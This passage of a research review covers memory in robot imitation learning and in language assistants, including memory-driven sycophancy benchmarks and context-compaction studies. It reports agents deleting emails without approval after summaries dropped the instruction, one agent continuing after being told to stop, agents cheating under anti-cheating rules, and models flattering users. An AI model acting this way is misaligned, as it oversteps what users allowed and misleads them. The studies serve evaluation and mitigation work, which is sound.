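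The researchers compared this method with plain history and with a method based on BPP's key moments. One task was to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl that hid them from view. Another was to open the drawer in which a second robot had put a cube. A third gave the robot two attempts to lift a bar level, so it had to use the first to find the balance point. The fourth task, done on a real robot, was to divide two or four cubes equally between two boxes that hid their contents.

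Workspace Models succeeded in 91.5% of attempts on average, compared with 66.8% for the key-moments method. They took about 49 milliseconds to plan each new set of actions, compared with 41 for a policy without long-term memory and about 200 for the key-moments method in the faster of two setups.

Dashora and colleagues also sorted the failures in simulation by type. In the drawer task, the policy without long-term memory mostly failed by opening the wrong drawer. With key moments, every failure was one of control, such as freezing while opening a drawer. With plain history, half the failures were wrong drawers and half were control failures. In the cube task, all the failures came from losing count, whichever method the robot used.

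The control failures may occur partly because key moments make the robot's inputs too regular. Policies trained with perfectly timed key moments still made mistakes. Randomly shifting the times by a moderate amount during training improved the policies, but larger shifts made them worse again. A robot can fail even when its summary contains the right events if it was trained only with perfectly timed ones.

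### What would reconcile the robot results

The studies disagree less than their main claims suggest. Sobol Mark et al. and Agarwal et al. both find that imitation learners given plain history do badly with few demonstrations and improve with more. They differ on how many demonstrations are enough, and the marshmallow task shows that this difference can be large.

Several differences in method could account for it. Sobol Mark and colleagues gave their plain-history policy four past images, three seconds apart, while Agarwal and colleagues gave theirs 92 consecutive observations, which are more likely to show the moment of a drop. The robots, cameras and bowls also differed. But denser history isn't always better. Dashora and colleagues report that their plain-history policy never succeeded when given every past frame, so they used spaced frames instead.

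It is also unclear whether more demonstrations would always close the gap, as they did in the mug task. In a simple simulation by Dashora and colleagues, an agent saw its goal only once, at a random time, and had to remember it until the end. With plain history, the agent did worse as the episodes grew longer, and its success appeared to level off as the researchers added demonstrations.

A decisive experiment would use one robot and one set of demonstrations to compare spaced images, consecutive images, key moments and learned summaries. It would test each with several network designs and amounts of data, and count memory failures separately from control failures. If plain history performed as well as the summaries in every condition, the summaries would mainly save data. If its performance levelled off below theirs, the cause would more likely be a distribution shift that expert demonstrations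 cannot correct.

### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the history | The current view is enough | The robot loses track of progress |
| Hide the previous action | The designer knows which feature is misleading | Other misleading features remain |
| Predict past actions | Past actions reveal progress | The same motion can follow success or failure |
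| Select key moments | Somebody can name the events, and a program can detect them | The program misses an event or reports a false one |
| Ask the demonstrator again | The expert can judge situations that the learner gets into | The expert's time is costly, or the situations are dangerous |

**Dropping history** rules out all the tasks above that depend on a hidden count, an earlier location or a previous attempt. A policy without memory can still succeed by guessing, so its success rate can make it look better than it is. In the block tasks, it can return the block to the right side half the time. In the marshmallow task, a robot that decided at random after each handful whether to press the button would stop after exactly two handfuls at most a quarter of the time. The policy that saw only current images succeeded 40% of the time, perhaps because the size of the pile gave it a clue or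 because it was lucky.

Removing history only after training is a poor test of whether a task needs it. In the kitchen tasks of Yang and colleagues, policies trained with ten steps of history succeeded 27.9% of the time when they could see only one, whereas policies trained with one step succeeded 47.2% of the time. In their memory task, a robot rearranges three blocks through a series of swaps. Success fell from 95% with about two and a half minutes of history to 28% with eight seconds, but the same caution applies because the policy was trained with the long history. Still, the policy succeeded in all 24 episodes that needed only one swap, whatever the length of history, so the short history did not disrupt its behaviour in general.

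A designer can also drop a single input. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, train a small network to correct the actions of a large robot model, using the difference between a human operator's action and the model's. If the small network receives the model's action as input, it can cancel that action exactly and has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. They prove that more data doesn't remove this problem, and solve it by leaving the model's action out of the small network's input.

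**Predicting past actions** helped in the mug and puzzle tasks, where knowing what the robot did reveals which stage it has reached. It didn't help in the drawer search, because the robot pulls away from a drawer both when the drawer is empty and when the robot has failed to grasp the keys. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear benefit from past-action prediction alone. It worked better in most of their tasks when they also trained the image-processing part of the network with short histories and then froze it. In the password task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing this part lowered the score of plain history from 55.5% to 43.5%, so the benefit may depend on the task or on how the network was first trained.

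Agarwal and colleagues recommend varying the history length during training instead. The network then learns basic skills from short histories, which have fewer misleading details, and can still use long ones. When demonstrations were few, this raised success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 over the best plain-history policy, depending on the task.

**Selecting key moments.** Somebody has to decide which events matter, as with the labels of a reward machine. In the marshmallow task, the question given to the vision-language model defined a drop as the gripper being open above the bowl after having been closed. This definition used gripper movements as a proxy for handfuls, and the robot sometimes pressed the button too early because the model had counted a drop when the gripper was empty.

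In DAgger, the best-known method for asking the demonstrator again, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data. This directly addresses the mismatch between the expert's histories and the learner's. According to Spencer and colleagues, the worst-case number of mistakes then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of the square of that number. DAgger can be impractical when the expert has to respond quickly or when the learner's mistakes are dangerous, as in driving.

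Operators can instead take over when they see the robot make a mistake. With two hours of human data, Guo and colleagues raised a robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. The four robot studies of memory used only demonstrations recorded in advance for training. If the main problem is that these recordings don't cover the robot's own histories, corrections collected on those histories are an obvious remedy to test.

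## Language assistants that keep or lose records of past conversations

The robots in the last section acted on their full history, on a few key moments or on a learned summary. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, have the same options with the text of past conversations. A stored record of a user's beliefs can make an assistant agree with the user when it should correct them. If a summary leaves out an instruction, the assistant may do something the user has forbidden.

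### How assistants carry the past forward

Each time an assistant replies, the language model can use only the text that the surrounding software sends it. The simplest method is to send the whole conversation, which works until the conversation exceeds the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in.

Software for long tasks uses context compaction, described in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). When the text fills about 90% to 95% of the model's context window, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. This can happen many times in a long session, and each new summary depends only on the previous one and on what has happened since,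 just as an automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next event.

Assistants remember a user between conversations by storing notes, such as "the user is vegetarian". A program extracts the notes from a conversation, later retrieves some or all of them, and inserts them into the text of a new conversation. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may extract notes after every message and Claude at the end of a session. Instructions that users have gotten such assistants to reveal suggest that the assistants usually insert all the notes at the start of each conversation.

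### Advice with two weeks of context

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than give accurate answers or honest judgements. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how real conversations affect it by having 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

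The researchers then gave several models ten requests for personal advice, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". They adapted the requests from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it never suggested the user had done anything wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, which was a set of notes a program had extracted from those conversations.

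| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

With a memory profile, the share of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault rose from about three in ten to about three in four. The paper reports this change, the largest, as "+45%", but the figure is a difference in percentage points, estimated by regression.

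The information in the profiles may not explain the whole effect. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the full conversations did not, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations unrelated to the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For these models, part of the effect of a student's own conversations may simply come from having a lot of earlier text.

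For political explanations, by contrast, context alone made no significant difference to students' ratings of how closely the explanations matched their views. The ratings were higher only when the model could work out a student's politics from the conversations.

The study used real conversations, so it shows what models do with the kind of information people actually reveal. It doesn't show how often assistants flatter people in everyday use. The researchers chose the questions, and another model judged the advice, agreeing with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial assistants directly, so they built the profiles with a simple method from earlier research.

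### Notes that keep a mistake and drop its correction

Researchers can control exactly what a user has said by testing with invented users. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark built from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, all with accepted answers. For each question, a language model generated a mistaken belief that would lead a user to a particular wrong answer. Two models then simulated a short conversation in which the user expressed that belief.

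The researchers asked five models the original question. Each model answered with no context, after the full conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from that conversation. The main measure is how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it got right without context. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
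|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Notes raised sycophancy in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate on moral dilemmas was 1.6% with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

Unlike the full conversation, Mem0's notes mainly kept the user's statements and dropped the assistant's replies, including any corrections. The notes on a moral dilemma averaged only 47 tokens, or a few dozen words, while the full conversation contained everything the user had said, so the cause cannot be that the model remembered too much.

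Bensal and colleagues tested this by changing the assistant's replies. With Mem0, the rate on moral dilemmas was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it had argued against it, so the correction barely changed the notes' influence. With Zep, which seems to retain some of what the assistant says, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the retraction also came from the user.

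Mem0 thus nearly merges two histories, one in which the assistant agreed with the user and one in which it objected. The lower limit on the loss from merging histories doesn't explain the harm, because the right answer is the same after both. A model could avoid the mistake by ignoring the note. Instead, like the robots that copied their own previous actions, the model relies on information irrelevant to the right answer, and the notes leave out the correction that would have signaled the problem.

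Two further tests separate the effect of selection from other possible causes. In the first, Bensal and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 either the notes or the full conversation in the same format. In a bare format, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was 27.7% with notes and 12.6% with the conversation. When both were presented as stored memories, the rates were 31.2% and 21.4%. Sycophancy was higher with notes in both formats, but presenting the conversation as a memory also made the model more likely to follow it. In the second test, they replaced the notes with ordinary summaries of various lengths. Sycophancy showed no steady trend with length, and on moral dilemmas it averaged 57% of the rate with notes.

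They also tried three changes to Mem0. To check that these didn't damage its memory, they used LoCoMo-MC10, a set of 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Correct on LoCoMo-MC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that notes may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
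| With summaries of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best, but their rate was still about twice that of the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues expect the summaries to deteriorate as conversations accumulate, because they have no way to reconcile new information with old. When the researchers included the assistant's replies, they labelled every message as the user's, and the resulting notes often recorded the mistake and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. A better version would record who wrote each message.

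### Notes used where they don't belong

An accurate note can also do harm if the assistant applies it to the wrong question. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each with a new question and 4 to 16 notes about a user. In 200 cases, notes from one part of the user's life could wrongly influence the answer to a question about another. In another 200, the notes contained beliefs or traits that should not affect an objective answer. In the remaining 100, the model needed the notes to answer the question.

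The median model failed on 53% of the first group and 97.8% of the second. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both, at 4% and 59%. The worst intrusions occurred when notes about a user's education influenced answers about health. When the researchers randomly swapped notes between cases, these failures became 2 to 12 times rarer, so the models were responding to particular notes rather than to the mere presence of notes.

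These rates are much higher than a user should expect in an ordinary conversation, because a search program generated the cases and favoured those on which models failed. A case also counted as a failure if any of three answers was bad, so a model that gave a bad answer half the time, independently on each attempt, would fail 87.5% of the cases. A search for failures can't show how common they are, although Pulipaka and colleagues consider the second group a fair approximation of the risk in real use.

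In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems with two models on five kinds of task. On factual questions where the user had earlier revealed a misleading belief or preference, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 18.7% of the time without memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue, and between 32.0% and 42.7% with the memory systems. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern.

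The full dialogue did much more harm here than in MIST, perhaps partly because of how the earlier assistant behaved. In MIST, too, the full conversation became more harmful when the assistant had supported the user's mistake, with a rate of 15.5% on moral dilemmas. The two benchmarks also used different models and questions. Both found that extracted notes do not reliably protect a model from a user's mistakes, but the advantage of keeping the whole conversation depends on what it contains.

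When a user's preference conflicted with evidence given in the dialogue, some memory systems worked better than giving the model the full dialogue. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 59.7% of the time with the full dialogue, 82.6% with a system called A-Mem and 4.3% with one called LightMem. In the tests with Qwen3-8B, LightMem usually retrieved the preference without the evidence, while A-Mem always retrieved both. Even so, Qwen3-8B was right only 25.9% of the time with A-Mem.

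Outdated notes caused a similar problem. Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only a user's latest preference, but only 26% of the time when Mem0 retrieved both the old and the new preference. A sufficient summary would need only the latest preference, or at least a clear record of which one replaced the other.

### Filtering notes and warning the model

An assistant can keep notes out of unrelated answers by retrieving only those that resemble the question. Pulipaka and colleagues measured resemblance with a standard numerical score and tried increasingly strict thresholds. At the strictest, intrusions fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures on questions that needed the notes rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter had removed almost everything useful. When another language model chose the notes instead, intrusions fell only to 31% and sycophancy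 hardly changed, but failures to use helpful notes rose only from 19% to 27%.

A note can closely resemble a question even when it should not affect the answer. For example, a note recording a user's opinion about a medicine closely resembles a factual question about that medicine, but the opinion does not change the facts. The assistant therefore has to judge whether a note should change the answer, as well as whether it is on the same topic.

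Warnings have a similar drawback. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model had the full dialogue, this instruction raised accuracy by 31.6 points on tasks where memory and evidence conflicted. But on tasks that called for personalisation, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer mostly made results worse.

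Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance with a more specific instruction to sort notes by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts. An automatic method had refined this instruction using examples of failures. This approach keeps the notes and tries to teach the model when to use them.

### Instructions that summaries leave out

Compaction can remove an instruction that the assistant must still obey. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user told it to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

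The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 (37%) of the other 75. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found almost the same proportion in 1,323 test episodes with seven models. Agents broke a rule in 38% of the episodes in which the summary had dropped it, and in 30% of all episodes after compaction. They never broke a rule while it was visible, or after compaction if the summary had kept it.

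In the inbox test, repeating the instruction after compaction helped only partly, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Such a summary gives the agent a proxy objective, and restoring the missing rule does not remove it.

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and checked whether the summaries kept them. On average, the summaries kept 17%, but the rate varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. The summaries were least likely to keep instructions about how to reach an answer or carry out an action. Instructions near the end of a conversation were usually kept more often, and emphasising them helped a little.

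Conversation length also mattered. In one setting, summaries of 10,000-token conversations kept about 90% of the instructions, but that share fell as conversations grew towards 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each one corresponded to many more possible histories.

Longer projects go through many summaries. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The prompt for each summary included an explicit instruction to preserve constraints, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth.

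If each summary dropped every remaining rule with the same probability as the first summary did, about 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differed widely. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

Task scores barely reflected this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed similarly whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The agents could check their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The half-finished program is like the visible cup in the coffee example, and a rule is like a spoken request that leaves no trace in the room.

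Salle and colleagues found that agents in these tests began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain the cheating. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing an instruction changes behaviour, because the violations there began only after compaction.

### What happens in real sessions

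To measure losses outside benchmarks, Salle and colleagues examined 44 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model found 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and a second model judged whether the next summary kept them. The second model classified 19% of the instructions as lost, while a judge from a different model family classified 24.5% as lost.

Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The overall loss rate of 19% therefore understates the risk for a user who has told an agent not to touch a certain file.

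The overall loss in these sessions was much smaller than the 83% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Those tests inserted instructions into usually unrelated conversations, which probably made the instructions easier to discard. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 instructions that occurred naturally in descriptions of programming problems, and no summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them. The choice of model probably matters too, since most of theirs were small or openly available.

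In a small sample of real sessions, Salle and colleagues measured which instructions people give and how often summaries lose them, but not whether the agents went on to violate the lost instructions. Controlled tests can measure such violations, but the rates depend on the scripts. In the inbox test, for instance, the user always said to continue without repeating the restriction. Neither kind of study measured how often assistants forget their own promises.

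In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. Yue then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The request had worked on a small test inbox. Yue explained in a post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

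Yue's account closely matches the later experiment, which Wang and colleagues modelled on it, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* makes clear that the account is Yue's own explanation. It is also incomplete, because the agent kept going after Yue had written "Stop don't do anything", and a summary made earlier could not have removed that message.

An ordinary software bug can also erase an agent's memory. Anthropic reported that a change on March 26, 2026 was meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive until the company fixed it on April 10. The bug erased the model's reasoning but not users' instructions.

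### A separate list of instructions

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the user's lasting instructions in a separate list. A small language model reads each message from the user and copies any such instruction to the list, which the software adds to the summary after compaction. The list kept 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions, depending on the type of conversation. The researchers also asked a model to choose between two actions, one of which followed the instruction. It chose that action about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% with the list.

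This program reads only the user's messages, and a similar design caused Mem0's problem. It works better here because users have the authority to give instructions. A user can require the assistant to wait for approval just by saying so, but saying that a medical claim is true doesn't establish that it is. A memory system therefore needs to record what kind of statement each note contains, such as an instruction or a factual claim, along with its content.

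Like the bit in the coffee example, the list also has to change when an instruction no longer applies. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the program only adds instructions. If a user says "wait for my approval" and later lifts the restriction, an assistant that keeps only the first message will continue to ask for approval.

### What assistants can't do without memory

A user who has told an assistant about a food allergy doesn't want to repeat it with every recipe request. General knowledge can't replace a note of the allergy, because the right answer differs between users who ask the same question. On Pulipaka and colleagues' 100 questions that required notes, the median model failed to use all the relevant ones in only 16.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2%. Models that made good use of helpful notes were not reliably better or worse at ignoring harmful ones, so there may be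 no fixed trade-off between the two.

Memory also lets assistants answer questions about conversations that would be tedious to search. The conversations behind LoCoMo-MC10 average 588 turns over as many as 32 sessions. Standard Mem0 answered 73.6% of the questions correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing at random among the ten options. The benefit of memory is probably somewhat smaller than that gap, because a model without memory could beat 10% by ruling out some implausible options.

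A note's influence on the model can be useful if the note is true. Bensal and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user was right, then looked at questions the model had got wrong without context. On moral dilemmas, the model switched to the correct answer about 87% of the time with notes from Mem0 or MemOS and 72% of the time after the full conversation, though the margins of error were wide. On science and medicine, both corrected roughly 40% of the answers.

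Notes can be more useful than the complete record if a model has trouble finding the relevant part. On Xiang and colleagues' personalisation tasks, Qwen3-8B was right 45.7% of the time with the full dialogue and 55.3% with notes from A-Mem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is better at using long dialogues, was right 60.3% of the time with the full dialogue and less often with every memory system. The best summary therefore depends on both the user's objective and the model using it.

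All of these benefits were found in tests with invented users or fixed questions. Jain and colleagues studied real users in real conversations, but they measured flattery and political slant, not whether the advice became more useful. A fuller test would give the same people an assistant with notes and one without, then count the requests the notes helped with and the answers they distorted.
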